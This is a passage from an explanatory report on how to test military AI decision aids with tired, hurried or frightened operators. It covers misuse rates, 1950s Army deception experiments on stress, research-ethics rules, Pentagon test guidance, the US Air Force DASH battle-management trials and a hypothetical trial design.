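Incident reports also lack comparison cases. Suppose that crews were short of sleep in seven of ten mistaken engagements. This sounds damning, but it means little without knowing how often crews were short of sleep when nothing went wrong. If *f* is the share of incidents with a tired crew and *g* is the share of all watches with a tired crew, then:

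- risk when tired ÷ risk when rested = [*f* ÷ (1 − *f*)] ÷ [*g* ÷ (1 − *g*)]

If tired crews account for 70% of incidents but stand only 40% of the watches, they are 3.5 times as likely as rested crews to have an incident on a given watch. If they stand 70% of the watches, the risk is the same for both groups. Incident reports alone don't show what share of watches tired crews stand. Navies could estimate it by collecting the same information about sleep and workload for a random sample of uneventful watches. Even then, a higher risk would not prove that fatigue caused the incidents, because tired crews may also be the ones in the most dangerous waters.

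Incident records leave out some errors. A navy knows when it has shot down its own jet, but an army may never learn that the people in a building it struck were civilians. The records also leave out near misses, including those in which an exhausted operator rightly distrusted the aid.

System logs can fill some of these gaps because they cover routine decisions as well as disasters. If the software records when each recommendation appeared, which evidence the operator opened and what they decided, analysts can compare quiet nights with busy ones, or the first week of a deployment with the tenth. The main weakness of logs is that nobody knows which recommendations were wrong, so analysts can measure only how often operators agreed with the aid. That rate can stay the same while misuse and disuse both rise. Armed forces could have other analysts re-examine a random sample of recommendations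 without seeing what the operator decided, but some targets would remain uncertain. Logs also cannot show whether an operator who opened a radar track studied it, or whether a colleague checked it and called out the answer.

Logs from wartime use could help judge a trial's psychological realism. Suppose operators in the trial spend 40 seconds on each recommendation and open the radar data for nine in ten of them. If logs from a real campaign show 12 seconds and three in ten for similar recommendations, the trial has failed to reproduce how people work in war, even if it raised operators' heart rates. The trial would probably also underestimate the misuse rate.

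## What do research ethics and safety rules allow?

Researchers may rush, tire and moderately frighten operators who consent. They would find it very hard to get approval to convince operators that they are in real danger. Psychologists working for the US Army did this in the late 1950s, and it is one of the few methods known to produce something like the fear of combat.

### Soldiers who thought they were under fire

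Mitchell Berkun, Hilton Bialek and their colleagues worked at the Human Resources Research Office, which George Washington University ran for the Army. They wanted to know why some trained soldiers fail to use their skills in battle. Their best-known account of the work is *Experimental studies of psychological stress in man* (1962), but they had already described their methods at a conference, in *Human Psychophysiological Response to Stress* (1959).

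The team first tried to simulate combat openly. Soldiers marched 12 miles, slept little, and then fought through a mock village and defended a foxhole while small charges of TNT exploded about ten yards away. The team found no evidence of stress. In a second trial, soldiers crossed rope bridges 60 feet above the ground while live rounds passed over their heads. Most said it was exciting and enjoyable. Blood tests showed a change, but physical effort may have caused it.

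In the third attempt, soldiers went through three days and nights of harassment, with little sleep and cold rations. A control group spent the same three days playing cards and reading in comfortable quarters. The two groups did equally well on the tests afterwards, and the comfortable group tended to be more upset. Berkun and colleagues concluded that soldiers generally believe the Army will not expose them to real harm outside combat.

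The researchers therefore hid the experiment from the soldiers. In one version, each soldier thought he had joined a field exercise. A driver left him alone at a radio post in a canyon to report passing aircraft. After about 25 minutes he heard over the radio that artillery shells were landing in the wrong place, and a concealed demolitions expert began setting off charges on the canyon side. The soldier's transmitter seemed to have failed. Headquarters told him a helicopter would collect him, but nobody knew where he was, so he had to repair the radio to be found. Hidden wires recorded how soon he started the repair and how quickly he finished each step.

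Ten of the 29 soldiers ran away. None of the 40 members of the two control groups did. They heard no explosions and had to repair the radio either to continue the exercise or to receive food and water. Average repair times for the soldiers who stayed under "fire" were no different from the controls', but they varied more on three of the four measures. Fear may have slowed some men and hurried others. The soldiers also chose a word to describe how they felt, scored from 1 to 11, with higher scores meaning more distress. The average was 8.2 under fire and 7.1 in the control groups, which the researchers did not count as a difference. From the questionnaire alone, they could have concluded that the bombardment had failed to distress the men, even though a third of them had fled.

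In another version, a soldier connected some wires, threw a switch and heard a five-pound charge explode in the canyon below. A recorded voice told him that the blast had badly hurt a man and asked whether he was sure he had done the wiring right. He then had to repair a telephone to call for help. The 28 men who went through this were slower at the repair than men who thought they were taking a test. The researchers also counted eosinophils, a type of white blood cell that becomes scarcer under stress, and found a drop in 15 of the 16 stressed men they tested. *Performance Decrement under Psychological Stress* (Berkun, 1964) describes other soldiers who believed that their aircraft was about to crash-land.

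These experiments show that what soldiers believed about the danger mattered more than how harsh the conditions were. Men who crossed a rope bridge under live fire enjoyed themselves, but others fled because they believed their lives were at risk when they were actually safe. None of the men had a decision aid, so the experiments cannot show whether real fear makes operators accept more wrong advice.

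As precautions, the researchers used only men in the Army's two highest categories of mental and physical fitness, watched or listened to them throughout, and kept medical staff nearby. A clinical psychologist explained the deception as soon as it ended. Each man joined a group discussion that evening and returned for another interview after a week or two, when the researchers found no lasting ill effects.

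This is fairly weak evidence that the experiments were harmless. The interviewers belonged to the team that had deceived the men, the follow-up was short, and new trainees may have been reluctant to complain. Berkun and colleagues noticed that a few men seemed angry at first but would not say so.

### Why a review board would probably refuse today

None of the soldiers had volunteered. The researchers argued that the experiments depended on surprise and that volunteers would not represent other soldiers. The Nuremberg Code, written in 1947 after the trial of Nazi doctors, had already required voluntary consent for experiments on people, but psychologists of the period often deceived their participants.

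The U.S. Code's *Limitation On Use Of Humans As Experimental Subjects* now bars the use of defence funds for experiments on people who have not given informed consent in advance. The Secretary of Defense can waive this rule only to develop a medical product that the armed forces need, and only if the research may directly benefit the participant, so a fake bombardment to test targeting software would not qualify.

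The right to withdraw is another obstacle, because people cannot withdraw from an experiment they do not know about. The men in the canyon could escape the simulated shelling, which they thought was real, only by running across rugged country, where they could easily have hurt themselves.

Professional standards also count against such experiments. Clarke's *Justifying Deception* quotes an older American Psychological Association rule that barred psychologists from ever deceiving people about physical risks, discomfort or unpleasant emotional experiences that would affect their willingness to take part. A researcher interviewed in Relias Media's *Deceiving subjects* says review boards would never approve many experiments from the 1950s and 1960s, but that milder deceptions remain fairly common.

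Planted errors often involve a milder deception. In the Naval Postgraduate School experiment on stress, for example, participants initially heard that the weaker AI partner was as reliable as the better one. This hid the experiment's purpose but did not hide any danger. Testers can reduce the deception further by asking operators to agree beforehand that they won't learn everything about the trial until it ends. A wrong recommendation can still surprise them, but they are unlikely to believe that a missile is really coming, because they know they are in a trial.

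### The current American rules

Two sets of rules govern American defence research on people. The first is the Common Rule, a regulation shared by many federal agencies and applied to defence by part 219 of title 32 of the Code of Federal Regulations. The second is Instruction 3216.02, which adds military requirements. It dates from April 2020 and was last changed on 25 July 2025, according to *DoW Issuances*, the official list kept by the Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense). Michigan State University's *MSU HRPP Manual Section 2-2-A* summarises the amended instruction.

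An institutional review board, a committee that includes people from outside the research team, must approve most of this research before it starts. Much depends on whether the board judges the risk minimal. Under the Common Rule, risk is minimal if the likely harm or discomfort is no greater than what people ordinarily face in daily life or in routine physical or psychological examinations.

Under the military instruction, the dangers that service members face on duty do not count as part of everyday life when deciding whether a study poses minimal risk, as Michigan State University explains. A researcher therefore cannot defend an electric shock by pointing out that soldiers face worse in war. A ten-second deadline would presumably still be a minimal risk, while a night without sleep followed by a drive home would not. Boards have to judge cases in between, such as a stressful mock interview,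 on their details.

Volunteers must know what they are agreeing to. Health.mil's *Consent Checklist* (2015), which follows the Common Rule, includes a statement that taking part is voluntary, that refusing brings no penalty or loss of benefits, and that people can stop at any time. If the risk is more than minimal, the form must also describe any compensation or treatment available for injuries. The civilian version of the rule, reproduced in Columbia University's *General requirements for informed consent (45 CFR 46.116)*, adds that researchers must give people enough opportunity to consider whether to take part and minimise "coercion or undue influence".

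Individual services add their own requirements. The Department of the Air Force's *Protection of Human Subjects and Adherence to Ethical Standards* (2024) introduced a section on artificial intelligence and now requires a review of scientific merit even for research that is exempt from the full rules. This review matters for stress trials because participants should not be deprived of a night's sleep for an experiment that has too few planted errors to measure a misuse rate.

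Britain relies more on a central body, the Ministry of Defence's research ethics committee (MODREC), which covers research on people that the ministry carries out, funds or sponsors. In the United States, the reviewing board can belong to a military laboratory or a university, and a defence official checks the university's review. A central committee should find it easier to judge similar stress trials consistently than separate American boards, which may differ greatly in their experience of military research.

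### Consent under military rank

Soldiers may not feel free to refuse a request from a commander whose orders they must obey. According to Michigan State University, the American instruction therefore bars superiors from influencing subordinates to take part and from being in the room while researchers recruit those subordinates or ask for their consent. If the risk is more than minimal and researchers recruit people in a group, the board must appoint an ombudsperson from outside the research team to watch the session and make sure everyone hears that participation is voluntary.

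Superiors still have some influence, because researchers need the command's approval to run the study. If a captain releases 12 sailors for an afternoon to hear about a sleep-loss trial, and nine of them later spend a night at the laboratory, the captain can easily work out which three declined. Researchers could make refusal less visible by giving those three something else to do at the laboratory that night, such as an undemanding task with normal sleep.

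Sailors may also worry that their results could harm their careers. An air-defence operator who accepts seven of eight planted errors leaves an embarrassing record. The consent form must warn of any risk to a person's security clearance or credentials and state that defence officials may inspect the research records. These warnings could deter the operators who have most reason to doubt themselves. The volunteers would then perform better than the crews who will use the aid, and the trial would underestimate the misuse rate.

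Payment can also put pressure on people. The instruction bars researchers from paying service members for taking part while on duty, with some exceptions. In the Navy's sonar experiment, Smith and colleagues paid $525 to participants who completed every part of the study. Participants could withdraw without penalty, but someone who wanted to go home at three in the morning would have had a strong reason to stay. Paying for each completed session would make it easier to leave, but more people might then drop out just as they became tired enough to provide useful data.

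### Research or a test of equipment?

These protections apply only if the trial counts as research on people. The Common Rule defines research as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalizable knowledge. An operational test has the narrower aim of finding out whether a particular system works for typical military users under realistic combat conditions. The instruction excludes operational tests from human-subjects research. It also excludes evaluations designed solely to assess a defence programme, as long as only the officials responsible for that programme use the results.

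| | Human-subjects research | Operational test |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Knowledge that applies beyond one system | Whether one system is fit for combat |
| How operators join | They volunteer | Commanders can assign them |
| Who reviews the risk to operators | A review board, with the command's approval | Commanders and safety staff |
| Whether operators can leave | At any time, without penalty | When their orders or the safety rules allow it |

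Operators in a test have some protection. The US Army, for example, requires a safety release that lists a new system's known hazards and the limits on its use before soldiers handle it. But safety staff mainly consider whether the equipment or the exercise could injure someone. A review board also has to consider whether the knowledge gained is worth the discomfort and whether people are free to refuse that discomfort.

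Many trials of decision aids could count as either testing or research. If a navy assigns 12 crews to use a new identification aid on their normal night watches, the trial looks like a test, because the crews would be tired anyway and the navy wants to know about this aid. If the testers also keep half the crews awake for 24 hours, collect saliva, and plan to publish an article about sleep loss and reliance, that part looks like research, because they have added strain to find out how it affects people in general.

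The argument for ordering crews to take part is reasonable. Commanders already order people to march all night and stand watch before dawn, and crews in war will not have volunteered to use the aid. A test limited to volunteers could mislead the navy about everyone else. Berkun and colleagues gave this as one reason for using soldiers who had not consented.

A commander could call the trial a test instead of an experiment and so impose a stressor that no review board would approve. A sailor who could have refused to take part in an experiment could then be punished for refusing. The need for a representative sample does not justify this compulsion, because the same argument would justify forcing people into almost any experiment.

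The source of the strain seems a better guide than the trial's name to whether testers should ask for consent. If a night watch is part of using the aid, or a hard march is part of normal training, ordering people to do it takes away no choice they would otherwise have had. If testers add electric shocks, frightening deceptions or an extra night awake to see how operators react, they are experimenting on the operators as well as testing the software, and should ask for consent.

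Testers can often combine ordered and voluntary participation. The navy could order all 12 crews to use the aid on their usual watches, then ask individuals whether they would also wear a heart monitor or stay awake longer. Anyone who declined would still contribute to the test. Only volunteers would take part in the experiment on extra sleep loss, but testers could check how much they differed from the others by comparing how both groups performed on ordinary watches.

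### Safeguards for tired and frightened people

Sleep loss is most dangerous when people have something else to do afterwards. The Berlin students could still diagnose faults before dawn, but their reactions had slowed about as much as if they had been drinking, so driving home would have been unsafe. In the Navy's sonar experiment, staff supervised participants overnight and arranged a lift home with an alert driver who had not taken part. Women also took a pregnancy test before the night without sleep.

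Researchers should screen out people with conditions that sleep loss can worsen, such as epilepsy or bipolar disorder. A ride home after the trial is not enough for a crew member who has a real watch the next evening, so commanders need to keep participants off hazardous duties until they have recovered. Recovery takes longest after several short nights in a row. The consent form has to mention any risk the trial poses to fitness for duty.

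Participants in trials that induce fear need a word or button that ends the stressor immediately, and they should practise using it. This is the main safeguard, but it may not be enough for soldiers, who have learned to carry on when they want to quit. Researchers also need rules, written before the trial, that oblige them to stop if someone faints, has chest pain, panics or no longer responds sensibly. A heart-rate limit can help, provided the doctor who sets it allows for physical effort.

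Somebody with no stake in the results should be able to apply these rules, because a researcher who has spent months arranging access to 40 operators has a reason to let a session continue. The 2011 version of the military instruction required an independent research monitor whenever the risk was more than minimal. The 2020 version dropped that requirement, according to the policy of Fred Hutch, a cancer research centre that takes part in defence-funded studies. Testers can still appoint a monitor, and they probably should in a trial that uses pain or fear.

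Simulated killing can cause distress long after the session. An operator who approves a strike that researchers made the aid recommend wrongly, and then sees pictures of dead children, may remember a real strike or conclude that they would have killed those children in war. Researchers should describe the pictures before people consent, let them leave without giving a reason, and have a clinician available that day and at a later follow-up. After the session, they should tell operators that they deliberately chose errors that were hard to detect, and how often other people missed them.

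Screening for past trauma protects people who are likely to suffer, but it also removes some of those with the most combat experience, and an operator may hide a history of trauma for fear that the navy will find out. Operators would probably disclose more in a private conversation with a clinician outside the chain of command than on a form. The clinician could tell the researchers only that an operator was unavailable.

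Some participants later value an experiment that disturbed them. In Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, participants believed they were giving another person severe electric shocks. A researcher interviewed by Relias Media says that many of them, though disturbed to learn they could harm someone, later told interviewers the experience was extremely valuable. But people may look for value in an ordeal they cannot undo, and some participants' gratitude does not help others who were harmed.

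### Hazards in live trials

A tired operator's mistake can at worst spoil some data in a laboratory, but it can kill someone on a ship or a firing range. Tired crews may drive vehicles into each other, fall from ladders on a dark deck or load a live weapon instead of a dummy. If the decision aid is connected to real weapons, an operator who accepts a false "hostile" label planted for the trial could fire at a real aircraft.

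Testers can remove most of this danger by separating the decision from its effects. Operators can use the real aid on a real ship with its weapons unloaded or electrically disconnected. Rested drivers can move the vehicles. Planted errors should involve only simulated contacts. A rested safety officer needs to see both the real and the simulated picture and be able to stop the trial, because the crew could mistake a real emergency for part of the scenario.

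These measures make the trial less like war. The crew knows that the missiles are disconnected and that a safety officer will catch its mistakes, so it may feel less fear or check the aid less. Testers should accept this loss of realism. They can study noise, motion, fatigue and teamwork in a live trial, and leave any experiment with severe sleep loss to a simulator ashore.

### How harsh should a trial be?

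The argument for harsher trials is that they could prevent deaths caused by a bad aid. If a navy tests an aid only on rested volunteers, the first exhausted and frightened crew to use it will in effect be test subjects who never consented, facing real missiles. A few dozen people might spend a miserable night in a laboratory so that thousands of others, including civilians who never agreed to the risk, do not depend on an aid that fails under strain.

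This argument assumes that the harsh trial would give the right answer and that someone would act on it. The first is doubtful because nobody has shown that reliance on an aid in any simulation matches reliance in combat. The second is doubtful if a navy has already decided to buy the aid. Researchers may also be poor judges of their own work's value. Herrera, writing about the ethics of deception, describes a critic's complaint that psychologists exaggerate the benefits of their experiments and play down the risks when they seek review board approval.

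The early Army trials further weaken the case for harsh conditions. Three days of harassment and little sleep made no measurable difference to soldiers' performance, so harsher conditions do not guarantee more useful results. The method that did frighten soldiers worked because they had not agreed to it, and adding discomfort cannot have the same effect on soldiers who know they are in a trial.

But caution can become an excuse for not testing at all, even though many useful test conditions involve little risk. Testers can impose short deadlines, interruptions, conflicting messages and ordinary night shifts without frightening or exhausting anyone. An aid that performs badly under those conditions may need to be redesigned before anyone tries it under worse ones. Good results would justify a harder trial only if its findings could still change how the navy uses the aid, for example by limiting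 how long an operator may work with it at night.

Testers can study severe strain in people who are going to experience it anyway. A navy that already runs a survival course could ask trainees to use a decision aid for 20 minutes at the end of the course, which would add little to the hardship. Testers would need to get consent before the course, while trainees were rested enough to think about it, and ask again before the session. Trainees would also need to know that refusing would not affect whether they passed, and that instructors would never see their results.

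## What do military test rules require, and what have recent trials done?

Binding US rules require testers to check whether operators notice when an AI system behaves unexpectedly, but the main test manual does not mention tired, frightened or hurried operators. Official guidebooks give more advice on strain, but one that names stress and fatigue excludes most decision aids. In one of a series of US Air Force trials in 2025, the organisers deliberately put operators under pressure. The published accounts include no measurements of that pressure and no misuse rate.

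### What the binding manual requires

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) has governed operational tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems since 9 December 2024. The armed services' test agencies must follow it, and for the programmes under closest oversight, only the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation can approve exceptions.

The manual does not mention operators' stress or fatigue, or the pace at which recommendations should reach them. The closest it comes is a requirement that testing draw on the science of human-machine teaming, including "quantitative cognitive and physiological assessments of human operators". Testers could satisfy this with heart monitors, reaction-time tests or workload ratings. The stated purpose of the assessments is to inform the system's development, and the manual does not specify the conditions in which to make them,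 so a team could comply by recording the heart rates of well-rested operators in a calm setting.

The word "workload" appears, but it means how much work the system can handle. An aid that sorted 500 radar contacts a minute would score well on this measure even if its operator could follow only ten.

The manual is more useful on errors, because it requires testers to evaluate whether users can recognise unexpected behaviour and react in time to prevent a bad outcome. Testers must also evaluate how well users can predict and interpret the system's actions, including when it is working outside its expected limits. Planting errors would be an obvious way to do both, although the manual does not require planted errors or a misuse rate.

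Testers must also use data that the developers have never seen, which can include erroneous inputs and examples unlike those in the training data. Such data could lead the aid to make realistic mistakes that nobody has to script. For example, a team could feed an identification aid a corrupted radar track, let it mislabel the contact, and record whether the operator objects. But the team could also use the corrupted track only to score the software, without involving an operator.

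Testers may still have to account for fatigue and stress, even though the manual does not mention them. It relies on other Pentagon issuances for general test procedures and for human systems integration, the practice of designing equipment around its users. An operational test also has to resemble combat, and a test director could reasonably argue that this includes lost sleep. But each director decides, and may find it cheaper and easier to test during the day.

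The manual also does not apply to generative AI or reinforcement learning. It concentrates on supervised learning, in which software learns from labelled examples. It therefore covers a typical aid that labels aircraft as friendly or hostile, but not one that uses a language model to write plans.

The manual was still on the Department of War's list of issuances in July 2026, with no amendments, but the office responsible for it has shrunk. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the operational test office cut to 46 people, about half its previous size. The cut does not change what the manual requires, since the services' own agencies plan and run the tests, but it leaves fewer people to review those plans. Those reviewers might object, for example, if a night-watch aid were about to be tested only with rested crews in daylight.

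Britain's counterpart is JSP 936, the Ministry of Defence's 2024 directive on dependable AI. It is also binding, but it covers governance and safety throughout an AI system's life, whereas the American manual covers only testing.

### What the guidebooks advise

Developmental testing takes place while engineers are still building a system, mainly to find faults early enough to fix them. Two Pentagon guidebooks from 2025 cover this stage, but they are advisory, so a programme can depart from them without permission.

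The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) passes on the recommendations of a framework that the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office issued in April 2024. The framework divides the relationship between people and AI into 13 topics, including trust, workload, usability and training. Several of its recommendations bear on strain:

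- Testers should measure workload in normal conditions and also in abnormal ones, as far as safety allows.
- In operational tests, they should check whether users understand the system's information during realistic spikes in workload.
- They should measure users' awareness of the situation with more than the users' own reports.
- They should assess training on representative personnel, and not on engineers, contractors or "golden" crews, meaning unusually good ones.

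Of these, the advice about workload spikes comes closest to a call for realistic tempo. Following it would expose an aid whose display makes sense for one contact but not for twelve at once. It would miss the effects of fatigue, because a spike in the early afternoon tests rested people. The guidebook also warns that people often become less engaged in their work as AI takes over their tasks, and suggests evaluating them after the system enters service. Drivers in NASA's simulator showed this problem when they grew drowsy while supervising a self-driving car.

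The advice on trust has a weakness. Testers should measure trust across operational conditions and compare it with the system's performance. The guidebook describes trust as calibrated when people's reliance on the system matches how well it performs. Suppose an aid makes 40 recommendations, of which 32 are right, and two operators each accept 32. Each operator's reliance is 80%, which matches the aid's accuracy whichever 32 they accepted.

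| | Operator C | Operator D |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted, of 32 | 32 | 24 |
| Wrong recommendations accepted, of 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Share of all recommendations accepted | 80% | 80% |
| Misuse rate | 0% | 100% |
| Correct decisions, if each case has two answers | 100% | 60% |

Both operators would pass a simple calibration test, although D accepted all of the aid's mistakes. Comparing reliance across conditions helps somewhat, because it can show whether operators follow the aid less in fog, where it performs badly. But within any one condition, this measure can hide misuse, as the agreement rate did for operators A and B.

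The guidebook still appears to be in use. Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log* lists its release in February 2025 and no replacement between then and April 2026. This is only weak evidence, because the log also omits the second guidebook, which came out in September 2025.

That second document, the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), addresses strain more directly. It recommends measurements that "account for human factors such as stress, workload, and fatigue", to ensure that a team of people and machines performs consistently whatever state the people are in. It also warns that questionnaires about users' opinions are not enough, and that methods for evaluating such teams assume fairly predictable human responses, an assumption that may not hold in stressful environments.

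But the guidebook excludes "human decision aids that do not physically act". It covers a drone that chooses its own route to a target, but not software that recommends the target to an officer. Testers of decision aids can still borrow its methods, and they should, since an officer deciding on a strike at four in the morning can be as tired as one supervising a drone. But they would be acting on their own initiative and would have to justify the extra cost.

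### Ten seconds and 6,000 solutions

The US Air Force ran three trials of AI for battle management in 2025, under the name Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. Battle managers direct aircraft and other forces during an operation, for instance by deciding which weapon should attack which target. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* describes the first trial, a two-week event in Las Vegas in April where software developers worked beside serving personnel and built prototypes.

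In DASH 2, that summer, crews had to choose the best available weapon system to destroy an identified target. Developers from six companies and one military team watched crews do the job unaided, then built tools to help them. In the final demonstrations, the organisers compared people working with and without the tools on speed, quantity and quality.

This is a sensible comparison for a decision aid, but most of the published results concern the software's output. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reports that machines produced recommendations in under ten seconds and generated 30 times as many options as human-only teams. It also reports that the software was about as accurate as people. It does not report how long anyone then took to accept or reject a recommendation.

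That second interval could be long. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. Looking through one company's solutions at five seconds each would take more than eight hours. The software would have to rank the solutions and show the operator the top few, so the operator's decision would depend heavily on a ranking that is hard to check.

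Even without planted errors, DASH 2 may have produced the data needed to calculate a misuse rate, which is how often people follow the software's mistakes. One algorithm's recommendations were valid only 70% of the time, although a single adjustment would have raised that to more than 90%. An operator who considered 20 of its recommendations would have seen about six invalid ones. The researchers could calculate the rate if they logged which invalid recommendations the operators accepted.

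The Air Force Research Laboratory's 711th Human Performance Wing, which studies how people work with military technology, collected data on operators' performance, workload and teamwork. The Department of War's press release contains no figures from this work, only the conclusion that AI can speed up decisions while people stay at the centre of the process. The researchers may well have measured more than the press release reports.

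Official assessments of DASH 2 also differed in tone. The press release was enthusiastic, but another official gave a more measured analysis days later, according to The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*.

### Nineteen minutes against one

In DASH 3, held in September 2025, operators from the United States, Canada and Britain worked on whole plans, which the military calls courses of action, using tools from six companies and an Air Force team. Some problems were standard Air Force work, such as planning an airstrike or finding new bases for aircraft after an attack. Others were less familiar, such as protecting a disabled, drifting Navy ship.

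Henley (2026) reported the results for the Air Force in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*. People typically took about 19 minutes to produce courses of action, and 48% of their options were "viable and tactically valid". The software took less than a minute, and 97% of the best tool's recommendations were viable.

The two percentages are not quite comparable, because the figure for people describes typical performance while the figure for software comes from the best of several tools. Some of that tool's lead over the others could be luck. If seven equally good tools each produced 30 plans, and each plan had a 90% chance of being viable, the top score would average about 97%. Luck of this kind could not plausibly explain a 49-point gap between software and people, but the average across all the tools would be a better guide to what a navy or air force would get if it bought one.

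The winning tool's developers had prepared its inputs by standardising the data, adjusting the spreadsheets and translating the written guidance into a form the software could use, as the trial's director, Colonel John Ohlund, explained in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. The tool's time of under a minute presumably excludes this preparation. The human planners received the same briefing of about 20 pages, and many forgot or misremembered parts of it when they had to plan.

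It is also unclear who decided which plans were viable. Breaking Defense reports only that the Air Force evaluated them, and Henley does not identify the judges. Their judgments may have been biased if they knew which plans came from software. An officer who expects a machine to make odd choices may mark its plans down, and one who helped to run the project may be generous. The accounts also omit the number of plans and the criteria for judging them, so a plan could have failed because it would have led to the loss of aircraft or because it left out a minor detail.

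### Were the DASH operators under stress?

The organisers of DASH 3 intended the operators to be under stress. "They have to be stressed," Ohlund told Breaking Defense, describing a setting in which people had to produce a plan immediately. The operators had an hour for problems that involved air, sea, space and electronic warfare, although most had trained mainly for air operations. One junior participant had two years' training and no experience with electronic warfare. The operators also had to use unclassified stand-ins for the networks and data they knew, because getting new software approved for classified systems can take months.

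These conditions probably produced time pressure and a heavy workload. It is less certain that they produced acute stress, because neither account includes heart rates, anxiety ratings or any other manipulation check. The deadline experiments described earlier show that a limit that sounds short can still leave people with enough time. Here the operators typically needed about 19 minutes for their courses of action, but the accounts do not give the number of problems they had to solve within the hour.

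There was also no published comparison with operators who had more time or more familiar problems, so the 48% figure doesn't show how much the strain harmed planning. Experienced planners with three hours might have produced viable plans nearly every time, or they might have failed too. Ohlund treated the unfamiliar scenario as an important caveat to the comparison with software.

None of the published accounts describes imposed fatigue. Each DASH lasted about two weeks, but two weeks of working days is very different from a battle in which crews stand watch through the night. The accounts also do not mention planted errors in the tools' advice or how often operators accepted flawed plans.

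Henley reports that operators' trust grew as they used the tools. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, an American participant who was sceptical at first, said some of the outputs were "about 80% solutions" that made a good starting point. Using them this way was sensible if operators found the faulty 20%. Their growing trust over the two weeks could have made them less likely to look for it, but the published results do not show whether this happened.

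Her remark also shows why misuse is harder to define for plans than for labels. An operator can accept a plan, reject it, or keep most of it and change one part. To address this, testers could plant a flaw, such as a refuelling aircraft that arrives after the fighters have run out of fuel, and record whether the operator's final plan still contains it.

An operator who reviews 100 of the best tool's plans will see only about three bad ones, which makes planted flaws more necessary. Because the simulation could not include weather properly, staff used "white cards" to tell participants about events such as a closed airfield. The same cards could deliver late news that makes an approved plan unsafe, requiring the kind of revision missing from the sleep-loss experiments.

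Planted flaws would also test the safeguard the Air Force relies on. Lieutenant Colonel Shawn Finney, whose squadron helped to run the trials, told SIGNAL Media that a person will always make the final decision. In DASH 3, more than half of the options people produced under pressure were not viable. The same people might still have caught most of the software's errors, because checking a plan is often easier than writing one. But if they lacked the knowledge to write a sound plan for a drifting ship, they may also have missed flaws in the software's plan.

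The experiments continued in 2026. *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Test* (Host, 2026) reported faster decisions and better human-machine teamwork in a related battle management experiment. *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* (Edwards, 2026) described another DASH that September.

### When a test lasts for several days

An operational test of a command system that runs day and night will tire its operators whether or not anyone plans to study fatigue. Testers can learn little about the effects of fatigue that merely occurs during a test. Such tests are still a tempting source of evidence, because the job itself causes the fatigue and testers do not have to keep anyone awake for an experiment.

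Suppose crews use an identification aid for 72 hours and accept 30% of its wrong recommendations overall. That misuse rate might have been constant, or it might have risen from 20% on the first day to 40% on the last night, and the overall figure would not show which. To detect the difference, testers would need to log each operator's sleep, give a short vigilance test on each watch, spread planted errors evenly over the three days, and report the misuse rate for each watch. Practice could still mask the effect of fatigue, as it may have done in the Navy's sonar experiment, unless some relief operators joined on the last day after the same amount of practice elsewhere.

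### How the trials compare with the rules

DASH was a series of experiments with prototypes, and Ohlund told Breaking Defense that none of the third trial's tools was ready for operational use. Anything the Air Force left out therefore did not violate the test manual. The comparison below shows how much more work a tool like these would need before it could enter service with good evidence about operators under strain.

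| | Binding manual | Guidebooks (advice) | Published DASH accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators' workload | Cognitive and physiological assessments, with no conditions specified | Measure it in normal and abnormal conditions | Researchers collected data in DASH 2, but the accounts have no figures |
| Fatigue | Not mentioned | Account for it when testing autonomous systems | None described |
| Acute stress | Not mentioned | Account for it when testing autonomous systems | Organisers intended it in DASH 3, with no published measurement |
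| Tempo | No required pace of decisions | Test understanding during realistic workload spikes | One hour for unfamiliar problems in DASH 3 |
| Reaction to the aid's errors | Evaluate whether users recognise unexpected behaviour | Compare trust with the system's performance | No published misuse rate |

DASH 3 put operators under pressure that the manual does not require, but the manual requires more on the aid's errors than the published trials show. A programme that combined the two would test whether hurried, tired operators recognise the aid's mistakes. The manual already authorises testers to do this, but a programme office that wants a favourable report can satisfy its wording with a much easier test.

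## How can a trial separate the effect of stress from everything else?

A trial can isolate the effect of stress if testers choose at random which operators to strain, keep everything else the same, and also have strained operators do the job without the aid. Testers must also plant enough errors to detect a change in the misuse rate, which is difficult because an operator who catches one error may be more careful for the rest of the session. The hypothetical trial below shows how testers could deal with these problems.

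### An invented trial of an aircraft identification aid

A navy wants to know whether tired, hurried crews will catch the mistakes of an aid that labels aircraft as friendly or hostile. On difficult contacts, the aid is right 80% of the time. Testers recruit 144 trained operators and randomly assign them to four groups of 36.

Two groups sleep at the test centre from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m., and the other two stay awake all night. Everybody starts work at 7 a.m., so the time of day cannot explain a difference between the groups. One rested group and one tired group have 30 seconds for each aircraft, and the other two have 8 seconds.

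Each operator identifies 40 simulated aircraft with the aid and another 40 without it. The testers have prepared two sets of similar difficulty and chosen eight aircraft in each for the aid to mislabel. Operators who work through a set without the aid see the same eight aircraft unlabeled.

| Comparison | What it shows |
|---|---|
| Rested and tired operators, with the aid and 30 seconds | How lost sleep changes reliance when there is time to check |
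| Rested operators with 30 and eight seconds, with the aid | How haste changes reliance |
| The effect of lost sleep at 30 seconds and at eight | Whether haste changes what tiredness does |
| Rested and tired operators, alone | How lost sleep changes the ability to identify aircraft |
| Tired operators, with the aid and alone | Whether the aid helps them |

The invented trial assigns the two deadlines to different people because the follow-up to Rice's drone experiments suggested that people who get used to following an aid when hurried can keep doing so when they have more time. *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (2026), an experiment on trust in advisers who used AI, used separate groups for its conditions for a similar reason. Separate groups require more participants, so the trial reduces the number needed by having everyone work both with the aid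 and without it.

### Why tired operators must also work alone

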